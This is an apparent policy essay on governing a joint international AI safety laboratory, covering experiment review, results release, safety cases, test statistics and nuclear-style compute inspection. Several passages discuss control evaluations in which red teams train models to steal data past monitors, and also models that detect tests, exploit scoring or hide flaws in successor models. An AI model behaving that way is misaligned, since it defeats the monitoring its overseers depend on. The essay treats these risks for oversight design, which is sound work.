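The laboratory could not ban everything in the table, as the American policy bans its seven outcomes, because researchers need a deceptive model to test whether a monitor catches deception. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) even recommends that developers retrain open models for harm before releasing them, to see what a criminal could do with them. The American rules would forbid the biological equivalent. The difference is defensible for weak models,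 because a laboratory can run one in a sandbox and delete it afterwards, and an escape would do little damage.

NTI's question about safer alternatives is therefore the most useful one to copy. Reviewers would ask whether the experiment could use a smaller model, whether a harmless trait, such as secretly inserting a particular word, could replace the dangerous one, and whether the team will delete the weights at the end. They would approve many experiments on small models but only a few on large ones.

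A short list of outright bans would still help. If the founding treaty forbids some experiments, such as training the strongest model to defeat the laboratory's own monitors, the director has no power to approve them. The laboratory then doesn't depend on a director refusing them for decades, which MIRI's leaders doubt anyone could do.

If the laboratory runs 1,000 experiments a day and 1% of them trigger a review, it gets ten new cases a day. At 90 days per case, 900 would be open at any time. The panel would therefore have to approve types of experiment in advance, with limits on model size, tools and output. Software could then compare every run with its approved plan, which is far better than auditing 25% of runs, and people would review only new types and exceptions. Bloomfield and colleagues warn against reviewers who are also the scientists' patrons, so the panel should not report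 to the official who needs the laboratory to produce results.

### What rival states can share

A joint laboratory with the United States and China among its members would also have to decide which experiments the two countries can do together. In biology, the US government has mostly refused joint work. Its 2026 policy forbids federal funding for any life-science research in "countries of concern". Under the 2024 rules, NIH listed seven such countries, including China and Russia, where it would not fund the riskiest work (West and Bohn, 2025, *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research*). A similar rule for AI would make a joint laboratory with China impossible.

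Bucknall and colleagues look for a more selective answer. They judge each area of research by four risks:

- It could make AI more capable everywhere.
- It could help the rival catch up or pull ahead.
- It could reveal other secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's power grid.
- It could give a hostile partner a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a flaw in shared software.

They apply these to four areas in which governments already cooperate or experts have called for it.

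| Area | Main risks | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Verification: ways to check claims about a model or a data centre | Inspectors may see secret equipment; a partner may build in a way to cheat | Well suited |
| Protocols: shared standards and best practices | Few, since they write down what all sides know; states may bend standards to their advantage | Well suited |
| Infrastructure: shared computers and software | Partners may use them for other purposes or tamper with them | Harder |
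| Evaluations: tests of ability and safety | Methods for drawing out a model's full ability also improve it; some tests reveal military secrets | Harder |

Bucknall and colleagues qualify their verdicts. Even in the harder areas, they think cooperation may be worthwhile, and they find parts that seem safe to share, such as testing how well monitoring systems work or measuring whether a model gives biased answers. They suggest making verification harder to cheat by developing the tools in public and paying people who find flaws.

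The study is less encouraging for a joint laboratory than its conclusion suggests. One of its examples of infrastructure is a shared research cluster, so the laboratory would fall into one of the harder areas for cooperation. The four areas also leave out methods for training a model to do what people intend. These methods would be a large part of the laboratory's work and, as training with human feedback showed, can greatly improve the product. Rivals could begin with verification, which a treaty needs anyway, and add more sensitive work once they have some experience of working together.

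The Singapore Consensus is more optimistic. It came out of a meeting in May 2026 and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Alibaba, Huawei and Tsinghua University, all speaking for themselves. Casper and Mindermann, two of its lead writers, cite Bucknall and colleagues for the view that research on AI's risks is often "an area of mutual interest", at least outside sensitive intellectual property. They add that agreeing on priorities and sharing much of what researchers learn creates little or no competitive disadvantage.

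The Consensus goes further than the study it cites, by Bucknall and colleagues. Its priorities include more demanding tests of a model's skill at cyberattacks and experiments that measure how much a model helps someone build a weapon. Bucknall and colleagues place such tests among the harder areas for cooperation because they can expose secrets and show a rival what to aim for. The two documents are compatible if countries agree on which questions matter and then run the sensitive experiments separately, but in that case the Consensus supports coordination much more than it supports a shared laboratory.

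### Restricting research itself

MIRI's draft treaty would restrict research as well as computation. Under the text on If Anyone Builds It, each country would have an agency to explain the restrictions to researchers and punish violations severely enough to deter others. The agency would also run a secure system for people to report forbidden discoveries they made by accident.

The treaty's international body could interview people who used to work on restricted topics or now work on closely related ones. It could track where the former specialists live and who employs them, and place auditors permanently in high-risk organisations. A note to the text suggests that countries might treat deliberate attempts to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

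One objection is that nobody can inventory ideas the way a laboratory inventories its pathogens, and two researchers who have never met can have the same idea. Even pathogen inventories can miss samples, as the forgotten smallpox vials near Washington show. A ban also has to describe the forbidden research clearly enough for people to avoid it, and that description shows others what to look into.

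*If Anyone Builds It* proposes monitoring AI researchers instead, and there may be few enough of them to make this practical. Its notes quote David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a leading model with a huge computing budget.

Nuclear history offers some support for keeping ideas secret. In 1940 Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists got a misleading result from their own graphite and chose heavy water, which was much harder to obtain. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission, concluded that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project. In 1979 the US government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from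 printing an account of how a hydrogen bomb works, which the writer had compiled largely from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information.

Secrecy can delay the spread of an idea, sometimes at a critical time, but it works less well as more people know enough to find the idea themselves. The delay may be shorter in AI, because companies are building AI systems that do research. An inspector who interviews 150 specialists will learn little about what thousands of AI agents have worked out in a private data centre.

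The treaty could also drive away the specialists a joint laboratory would need. Much control research borders on restricted topics, so the best researchers could face interviews, audits and the risk of prosecution for a discovery they did not intend. The treaty's notes mention a better precedent, the International Science and Technology Center, which has paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research since the 1990s. A joint laboratory could do the same for AI researchers whose old work has become illegal, and its building would be designed to contain any accidental discoveries.

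## Releasing results only once they are shown to be safe

A committee approves an experiment before its results exist, so someone has to decide afterwards whether the results may leave the laboratory. In *We Can Prevent AI Disaster Like We Prevented Nuclear Catastrophe*, a 2023 article for *Time*, Miotti wrote that MAGIC's breakthroughs "will only be shared with the outside world once proven demonstrably safe".

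### What the rule leaves undefined

The MAGIC design words the safety standard in two other ways. Hausenloy and colleagues want the laboratory's first products to be "verified to pose no safety risks", but would allow work on general-purpose systems to begin once the earlier ones are "deemed to be sufficiently safe". Hardly anything could meet the first standard, and the second depends on who makes the judgement.

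None of these wordings specifies who must be safe, in which uses, on what evidence or in whose judgement. A model that finds software flaws can help a hospital's security team repair its systems or help a thief break into them. An assistant that is harmless when answering questions may become dangerous when a company lets it run the payroll. Reviewers may disagree about whether a week of tests is enough or a mathematical proof is needed. The reviewer could be the team that built the system, the laboratory's director or a council of member states.

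Miotti compares MAGIC with existing rules for dangerous research, which ban work on lethal pathogens or confine it to high-containment laboratories, and have regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) supervise most drug research. The FDA is the better model for releasing results. A company applies to sell one drug, at a stated dose, for a stated illness. It submits controlled trials, and independent officials judge whether the benefits outweigh the risks for those patients. The company does not have to prove the drug harmless, and many cancer drugs are toxic. A joint laboratory could likewise release each output to a stated group for a stated use, once people outside the research team accept evidence that the risk is below a set limit.

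### Sorting the outputs

What counts as good evidence depends on what is leaving the building.

| Output | What reviewers need to check | Can the laboratory take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | Whether the theorem means what people think, and what others could do with it | No |
| Scientific finding | Whether other teams get the same result, and whether it is dual-use | No |
| Control method | Whether it works on other models, and how much capability it adds | No, but it can warn users |
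| Narrow tool | How it performs at its task, and whether someone could reverse its purpose | Only if it runs on the laboratory's computers |
| General model offered as a service | Behaviour across many tasks, and safeguards against misuse | Mostly |
| Model weights | Everything that other people could turn the model into | No |

A machine-checked proof is the easiest kind of result to verify. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, so the author's honesty does not matter. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI used a team of 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Nobody can read everything that so many agents write. If they deliver a proof in a checker's language, people need to read only the statement of the theorem, and the laboratory can delete the rest. A correct proof can still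 do harm. One that contained a fast way to factor large numbers would let people break much of the encryption that banks use.

Before release, other teams should replicate scientific findings, and the findings should pass the dual-use review described in the last section. Control methods need more care than most findings, because a flaw in a method affects everyone who relies on it. If the laboratory recommends a monitor that misses a certain kind of deception, companies worldwide may relax their other precautions. Reviewers should therefore test each method on models from several developers before recommending it.

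Some narrow tools can do harm, although MAGIC would begin with them because they seem harmless. In an experiment published in 2022, scientists at a small American drug company took a program that normally searched for medicines with low toxicity and set it to search for high toxicity instead. In under six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. Years of testing the program at its intended job might not have revealed that it could do this.

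A laboratory that offers a general model as a service keeps the weights, so it can start with a few users, record how people use the model, refuse some requests and withdraw it. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI reserves its models' strongest abilities in cyber defence and the life sciences for experts it has vetted. Withdrawing a model does not fully undo its release, because outsiders can collect its answers and train a copy on them, a practice called distillation.

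Publishing weights gives up all of these controls. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later somebody posted them publicly online. To show that weights are safe to publish, reviewers would have to consider anything people might later train the model to do, including with methods that do not exist yet. It is hard to see what evidence could show this for a model stronger than those already public, so a joint laboratory should probably never release the weights of such a model.

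### Secret until cleared

American law already has a release rule for nuclear weapons information. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called "restricted data", which now covers the design of nuclear weapons, the production of their materials and the use of those materials to generate energy. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists, before any official has seen it. The Energy Department can release it only after finding that publication poses no "undue risk" to national security.

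The rule also covers people who have never worked for the government. In 2001 the department classified a laser method of enriching uranium that an Australian company, Silex Systems, had developed with private money. It is uncertain whether the law can stop private citizens from publishing, because the government dropped its case against *The Progressive* in 1979 before a higher court could decide. A joint laboratory could avoid this problem by writing the same default of secrecy into its employment contracts. Every result would then stay inside the laboratory until somebody cleared it, including results that nobody had thought to list. In the bird flu dispute, by contrast, reviewers considered secrecy only after the papers were ready to print.

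Default secrecy has caused problems. The 1946 Act cut off Britain, which had helped to build the bomb and then spent years developing its own. It also kept American companies from learning how to build power reactors until Congress loosened the law in 1954. Officials who decide whether to release secrets have an incentive to refuse, since a bad release can end a career and an unnecessary refusal rarely does. The deadlines and appeals that Bloomfield and colleagues propose for virus data would reduce this bias.

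People also release information that they should have withheld. In March 2006, under pressure from members of Congress, the US government began posting captured Iraqi documents on a public website. Weapons experts complained that some of the papers explained how to build an atomic bomb. The government took the site down in November, after *The New York Times* asked about the complaints, but by then anyone could have copied the papers.

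These reviewers examined documents, which a physicist can read and judge, but nobody can tell what a model will do by reading its weights. Biologists face a problem closer to this one when they need to show that a tube of clear liquid no longer contains anything alive.

### Dead samples that were alive

Scientists often need to study a pathogen with equipment that a high-containment laboratory does not have. They may take a sample out once they have inactivated the pathogen, which means killing it with heat, chemicals or radiation while keeping the parts they want to study.

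In 2004 two researchers at China's national virology institute in Beijing caught SARS, although neither had worked with live virus. The outbreak grew to nine cases, including the two researchers, and one researcher's mother died. Investigators traced the infections to virus that staff had treated with detergent and moved to an ordinary laboratory without properly confirming that the treatment had inactivated it.

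A larger failure came to light in May 2015, when a company in Maryland grew live anthrax from a sample that was supposed to be dead. The sample came from Dugway Proving Ground, a US Army site in Utah that killed anthrax spores with gamma rays and sent them to laboratories developing detectors. The Defense Department tested Dugway's stocks and found live spores in 17 of 33 batches. Over about a decade, shipments had gone to well over a hundred laboratories in the United States and abroad, though nobody fell ill.

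Dugway checked its batches for growth before shipping them, but the check was too weak to show that no live spores remained. Radiation kills a proportion of the spores, so the number of survivors depends on how many there were at the start. A dose that spares one spore in ten billion leaves about 100 alive in a batch of a trillion. The check also covered only a small part of each batch. If a tube contains ten live spores and a technician tests 5% of the liquid, the chance of missing all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Damaged spores may also need time to recover before they grow, so a test done too soon can miss them.

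A year earlier, scientists at the CDC checked too soon whether anthrax had been killed. They treated the bacteria with acid, put some on a plate, saw no growth after 24 hours and sent the rest to less secure laboratories. A week later somebody noticed bacteria growing on the plate, which was still in the incubator. GAO later counted 21 cases of incomplete inactivation in the United States between 2003 and 2015, and thought there had probably been more.

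AI reviewers could easily repeat these mistakes. A safety method that works on a small model may leave more problems in a large one, just as Dugway's radiation left more live spores in large batches. A test that takes an afternoon cannot find behaviour that appears only after a week of work. Ten years without a complaint was poor evidence that Dugway's samples were dead, because a few live spores in a sealed tube usually harm nobody. Likewise, a model with a rare and dangerous fault may work well for a long time before anything triggers it.

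### Building a safety case

Engineers in several industries use safety cases to connect claims of safety to evidence. Britain extended the practice to offshore oil after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. Inspectors had mostly checked whether operators followed detailed rules. Under the new system, each operator had to argue in writing that its platform was safe enough, and the regulator had to accept that argument before the platform could operate.

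The writer starts with a precise claim, such as "letting 200 staff use this model as a coding assistant carries less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an escape", then divides it into smaller claims that together imply it, until each can be supported by a test, measurement or proof. In 2024 Joshua Clymer and three colleagues sorted the main arguments that an AI system is safe. A developer can argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, or that it would behave well even if it could do harm. For models too capable for people to assess, the developer might have to rely on the judgement of other AI systems that it has good reason to trust. Each argument is harder to support than the one before, and the easier ones no longer apply as models become more capable.

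A sketch published in January 2025, partly by researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute, shows how an argument from controls could work. It concerns an agent inside an AI company that might send out secret data. One team installs monitors and other barriers. A second team, playing the enemy, trains a model to steal the data and looks for ways past those barriers. The case then needs three claims to hold:

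- The attacking team has brought out the model's full ability to steal.
- The barriers work at least as well in real use as in the test.
- The company makes cautious estimates when it predicts real behaviour from test results.

Critics can attack any of these by showing, for example, that a more skilled team gets past the monitor or that staff regularly switch it off to save time. If they succeed, the case fails until someone repairs it, even if nothing has gone wrong. Anthropic published a report of this kind in October 2025, arguing that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 model was very low but not zero. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the report and agreed with its conclusion but not with all of its reasoning.

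OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, applies the requirement earlier, during training. The company wants structured safety documents before anyone continues a leading-edge run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unexpected behaviour. For the same reason, it kept its largest planned run on hold in August. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI*, it first wanted "more evidence of alignment" from smaller runs, meaning that its models do what people intend.

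A safety case can also become an expensive formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Engineers had completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet, but an official inquiry found that it had left many hazards unassessed. Its writers had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years. A joint laboratory should therefore have a separate team look for flaws in each safety case, and publish that team's objections with the case wherever secrecy allows.

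### How many tests are enough

Suppose a system fails in a proportion p of trials. If the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so after n trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A thousand trials without a failure support a bound of 0.3%, and a bound of one in a million requires three million.

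Three million tests take more than eight years at 1,000 a day. Unlike a biology laboratory, an AI laboratory can shorten this by running copies of the model side by side. With 10,000 copies and half an hour per test, it would finish in about six days.

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the tester then needs 4.7 million trials to bring it down to one in a million. If the laboratory retrains the model to remove the fault, the count strictly speaking has to start again, because the retrained model is a different system. Even a failure rate of one in a million may be too high, because a service that handles 100 million tasks a day would fail about 100 times a day.

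Layers of protection can reduce the number of trials needed to show that a model is safe. If 30,000 trials without a failure show that the model fails less than once in 10,000 tasks, and a monitor catches all of 300 staged failures, the monitor probably misses fewer than 1% of them. Multiplying the two bounds puts the rate of uncaught failures below roughly one in a million tasks, using about 30,000 trials instead of three million. This works only if the monitor is as good at catching real failures as staged ones.

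The formula also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Dugway's technicians could at least rely on spores to behave the same way inside and outside a test. A model that can detect a test may behave differently in real use, so clean trials are much weaker evidence that it is safe.

### The gates proposed in late 2026

AI companies have begun to propose their own conditions for moving a model forward.

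| Gate | What it holds back | What opens it |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC's release rule | Results and systems leaving the laboratory | Proof of safety, to an undefined standard |
| OpenAI's stage reviews | A model moving from research to staff use, then to the public | A safety review of the model and its safeguards |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Models above an agreed level of ability | Evidence of sufficient safeguards |
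| Amodei's proposed law | Use of a new leading model in AI research | 60 to 90 days |
| Anthropic's own commitment | The same | 14 days |

OpenAI's reviews are the closest to what Miotti had in mind, because their outcome depends on evidence. A model under research runs in isolation because the company does not yet trust its behaviour. As the model becomes available to staff and then to the public, OpenAI relies less on isolation and more on the model's training, filters that block dangerous requests, and investigations after the fact. Before a public release, the company examines the alerts the model triggered during staff use, and outsiders test the most capable models. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient.

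Under this system, a model with a dangerous ability can still be released. When OpenAI placed Astra in its highest category for cyberattacks, it required stronger safeguards for the release. That is sensible for a useful model, but it lets the company decide how much protection is enough. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, which it has since revised, an internal group recommended safeguards, and the company's leaders could accept or reject them. A board safety committee oversaw those decisions. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with OpenAI's restructuring. So the committee does intervene, but it belongs to the organisation whose products it reviews.

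On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Altman and Brockman want them even for well-behaved systems, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). To pass the first limit, a company would have to show that people can still monitor what its models do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the post leaves open where this limit is, who would check it and what would happen to a company that ignored it.

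### A yardstick for ability

Altman and Brockman would measure ability mainly by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model gives a probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely options.

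The idea of using perplexity to measure intelligence came from OpenAI's Pachocki, who published the company's figures a week earlier, although they show competitors where it stands. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) welcomes perplexity as one good measure among several. For an exclusive laboratory, it has an advantage over a compute threshold because it would register gains from better algorithms, which make a compute threshold outdated. However, inspectors would need access to the model to measure its perplexity, whereas they can count chips from outside.

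Anthropic's chief science officer replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan also published Anthropic's figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but made three objections to using it as a limit. Loss is measured before reinforcement learning teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems, so it misses much of what makes the model capable. Companies could easily game it. A limit on loss would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which loss does not measure. This could make models harder to control, because a model trained for high scores may learn to exploit flaws in the scoring.

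Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies. One reason is that they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 60. If one divides the passage into 20 tokens, its average loss per token is 3 and its perplexity is about 20. If the other divides it into 30, its average loss is 2 and its perplexity is about 7.4, so it looks far better. Measuring the loss per character on a common text would solve this, but the text would have to stay secret so that nobody could train on it. Faisal notes that outsiders cannot check OpenAI's published figures because OpenAI measured them on its own private code. A joint laboratory could keep the common text and run the comparison, which would be useful even without a ban on other developers.

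### Waiting instead of proving

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace at the frontier. The speed limits would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new leading model before using it in its own AI research. Amodei wants to prevent a loop in which each model quickly helps build a stronger one with little human oversight. Anthropic will start with a 14-day wait.

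MAGIC's rule covers only what leaves the laboratory, so it requires no safety check before a model is used inside. Yet a model that helps to design its successor can do lasting harm without leaving the laboratory, for instance by hiding a flaw in the new model. A joint laboratory should therefore treat the use of a model in its own research as a form of release that requires a separate safety case.

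Critics think the proposed waits are much too short. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested them in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by only about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models would lead to dangerously capable AI. At 14 days each, the waits would total 84 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and probably an agreement with China, since the American lead is much shorter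 than that.

A fixed wait also ends whether or not anyone has learned anything. Under American drug law until 1962, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. In September 1960 the agency gave Frances Kelsey, a new reviewer, the application for thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Kelsey thought the evidence of safety was poor and kept declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the clock each time, while the manufacturer pressed for approval. Late in 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects. Congress then required FDA approval before any new drug could go on sale. Amodei's wait would be safer with the same change. The 60 to 90 days would become a minimum for gathering evidence, and the model would stay out of research until reviewers accepted it.

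### The price of waiting

Delay can also lead to deaths. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) expects that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes of a father who died of an illness that became curable a few years later. Amodei still calls for slower progress so that work on preventing the risks can keep up.

As a rough calculation, suppose a new treatment would save 100,000 lives a year. Withholding it for 90 days would lead to about 25,000 deaths that it could have prevented. If the accident that reviewers fear would kill all eight billion people, the delay would still save more lives than it loses, in expectation, as long as it lowers the chance of the accident by more than about 3 in a million. This threshold is so low that the same calculation would justify almost any delay, so supporters also have to show that the extra days reduce the risk. A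 90-day delay would reduce it very little if nobody ran any tests during that time.

Setting separate release rules for each kind of output avoids much of this conflict. A laboratory can publish the formula of a medicine without releasing the model that designed it. The medicine then goes through ordinary clinical trials, which take years, so a few weeks of extra review would add little delay. Withholding a control method is harder to justify, because companies that run powerful models have to do without it in the meantime. Delay does the most harm with general models, since much of their value, like much of their danger, comes from uses that nobody planned.

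### The pressure to approve

People who want a result released can lobby for it, but those it might harm usually don't know they are at risk and so can't lobby against it. Deadlines add to the pressure to release. Congress set target dates for the FDA's drug reviews in 1992, and a 2008 study by Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved in the last two months before their deadline were more likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons. A joint laboratory can set deadlines for reviewers, but a missed deadline should count as a refusal.

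Competition has a similar effect. OpenAI says its pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". But investors do not always react badly to caution. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after it announced the 14-day wait and a delay of at least six weeks in training its next models. An exclusive laboratory would have no competitors, but its member states would still want the cures and profits they had joined for.

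Even when a test is run honestly, repeated attempts make a dangerous system more likely to pass. If a test wrongly passes a dangerous system 10% of the time, and the team makes small changes and tries again after each failure, the chance of a wrong pass within five attempts is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. MIRI's leaders expect people to give in after several failed tests, but a dangerous system may pass before they do. The laboratory should therefore record every attempt and demand stronger evidence after each failure. Teams should also have to explain what caused a failure before trying again, since a system that passes after unexplained changes may only have been lucky.

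Kelsey could keep withholding approval partly because the manufacturer did not pay the FDA's staff or choose its reviewers. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Their findings can inform the decision to release a model, but OpenAI still makes that decision.

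## Inspection and oversight from outside

Four organisations examine OpenAI's models from inside the company, at OpenAI's invitation. By contrast, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 obliges states without nuclear weapons to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they divert no nuclear material to bombs. A joint AI laboratory would need some inspectors to check the laboratory itself and others to confirm that nobody is training forbidden models elsewhere.

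### How nuclear safeguards work

Each state declares what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) count items such as fuel rods, take their own measurements and compare the results with the operator's records, according to NEI Magazine. This accounting is the main method, and seals and cameras support it. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container, though it does not prevent them from doing so. If the seal is intact, inspectors need not measure the contents again. In the late 2010s the IAEA had about 24,800 seals and 1,563 cameras in place. It says its inspectors made more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites in 2024.

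The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a bomb: 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that the figure allows for losses in manufacturing and is not the minimum for a bomb. The US Energy Department uses 4 kg for plutonium. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, at its members' expense. Moore sees an arguable "hole" in the system because a state might obtain enough for a bomb while staying below the official quantity.

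Inspectors also have to detect the diversion of nuclear material in time. Under the agency's rules, quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA’s safeguards for achieving timely detection*, the detection time should roughly match the time a state needs to turn the material into bomb parts, assuming everything else is ready. This conversion takes about a week for plutonium metal and one to three months for spent reactor fuel. In practice the detection goal for highly enriched uranium is one month, as the agency reminded Iran in July 2025 (IAEA, 2025).

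Accounting works badly where material flows in bulk. A plant might separate 8,000 kg of plutonium a year from spent fuel and measure it with an error of 1%, or 80 kg. If inspectors draw up one balance a year and accept a 5% rate of false alarms, a thief has to take about 260 kg, or 33 significant quantities, before they have a 95% chance of noticing. Monthly balances help a great deal, but large discrepancies have occurred. In 2003 Japan announced that its plant at Tokai had produced 206 kg less plutonium over 25 years than expected from its records. Officials attributed most of the gap to waste, radioactive decay and poor estimates. Seals and cameras matter most in such plants, because they can show that nothing left the building even when the accounts do not balance.

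Accounting for nuclear material also covers only what a state declares. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's nuclear centre at Tuwaitha and found the declared material in order, while Iraqi scientists worked on a secret bomb programme, partly at the same site. In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency introduced a voluntary additional agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared places and take swabs for traces of uranium and plutonium.

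The five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers accept inspection voluntarily, and the IAEA draws conclusions only about "selected facilities" in them, according to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The United States and China, which lead in AI, are both among the five, so an AI treaty modelled on compulsory nuclear safeguards would require them to accept a system they have never been under.

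Inspectors also depend on the host's consent. When Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which is more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA (2026) reports that it told Iran in January 2026 that, without declarations and access, it could not conclude that no material had been diverted. Iran replied that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards legally untenable. By then more than seven months had passed, while the agency's goal is to detect any diversion of such material within one month.

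### What inspectors could count

Counting cannot reveal the theft of model weights, because a thief can copy them and leave the originals in place. The agency's timing rule would not help either, because a stolen model, unlike stolen plutonium, is ready to use the same day, and even a daily inspection would come too late.

Training takes time and requires things inspectors can count, such as chips. One could define a significant quantity of chips as the number that could reach the compute threshold between two inspections. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, one chip performs about 2.6 × 10²¹ operations in 30 days. If inspections are 30 days apart, the significant quantity is the threshold divided by this figure.

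| Compute threshold | Chips, with monthly inspections | Chips, with yearly inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (MAGIC) | 390 | 32 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (common in early national rules) | 39,000 | 3,200 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP (Forethought's draft treaty) | 390,000 | 32,000 |

An inspectorate could plausibly notice 39,000 missing chips but probably not 32. The calculation also assumes that an inspection ends the violation, but a developer whose hidden chips escape notice can continue the same run the next month.

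Inspectors need a register of advanced chips to tell whether any are missing. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests giving each chip an identity number and recording every transfer. Reports from NVIDIA, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start. Inspectors would then audit the register at random. Belfield thinks this would probably catch a large diversion, and a simple calculation supports this. If 50,000 chips are missing from a register of ten million, checking 600 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If only 390 are missing, inspectors would have to check about 77,000 for the same chance. The audit would not detect chips that a state had made secretly and never registered.

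Inspectors can make some checks without a visit. They can send a chip a cryptographic challenge and time the response. Light travels about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip with a round-trip response time of two milliseconds or less is at most 200 km away. A slow response proves less, since the network may be busy. Inspectors can also monitor electricity use. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 50,000 chips draw 70 megawatts, which is hard to hide. But inspectors cannot tell from electricity use alone whether the chips are doing a forbidden training run or running a chatbot.

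To tell these apart, inspectors would have to account for computing time much as they account for plutonium. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights they are working on. The developer gives the inspector a record of the training run, and the inspector repeats a randomly chosen part of it and checks that the fingerprints match. If the declared runs account for all the time the chips were working, the developer cannot have used them for a secret run.

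Data centres pose the same problem as the plutonium plant. A data centre with 50,000 chips provides 36 million chip-hours a month. If inspectors cannot account for 1% of them, the missing 360,000 chip-hours amount to 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is more than MAGIC's entire limit. The same gap would hardly matter if the limit were 10²⁷ FLOP. Inspectors could therefore enforce a high limit reasonably well with methods like these, but a low one would require far better measurement than the nuclear industry has achieved.

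Inspectors at a nuclear plant rely mainly on accounting for the material, with seals and cameras as support. In the joint laboratory, they would have to rely mainly on seals and cameras, because they could not show that no copy of the weights exists elsewhere. They could seal the device that limits outgoing data, film the doors and the disk drives, and keep their own copy of the logs. They could then show that no copy had left by any route they know of, which is a weaker assurance than nuclear accounting aims to give.

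### An IAEA for AI

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency with the IAEA's three tasks: setting safety standards, checking compliance, and promoting research and shared benefits. It would grow out of national AI safety institutes, which are government bodies. The institutes would first test advanced models and agree on methods. Governments would then adopt common standards and monitor compliance remotely. Finally, inspectors would enter the largest data centres, but only to check randomly chosen chips for tampering, a limit meant to protect trade secrets.

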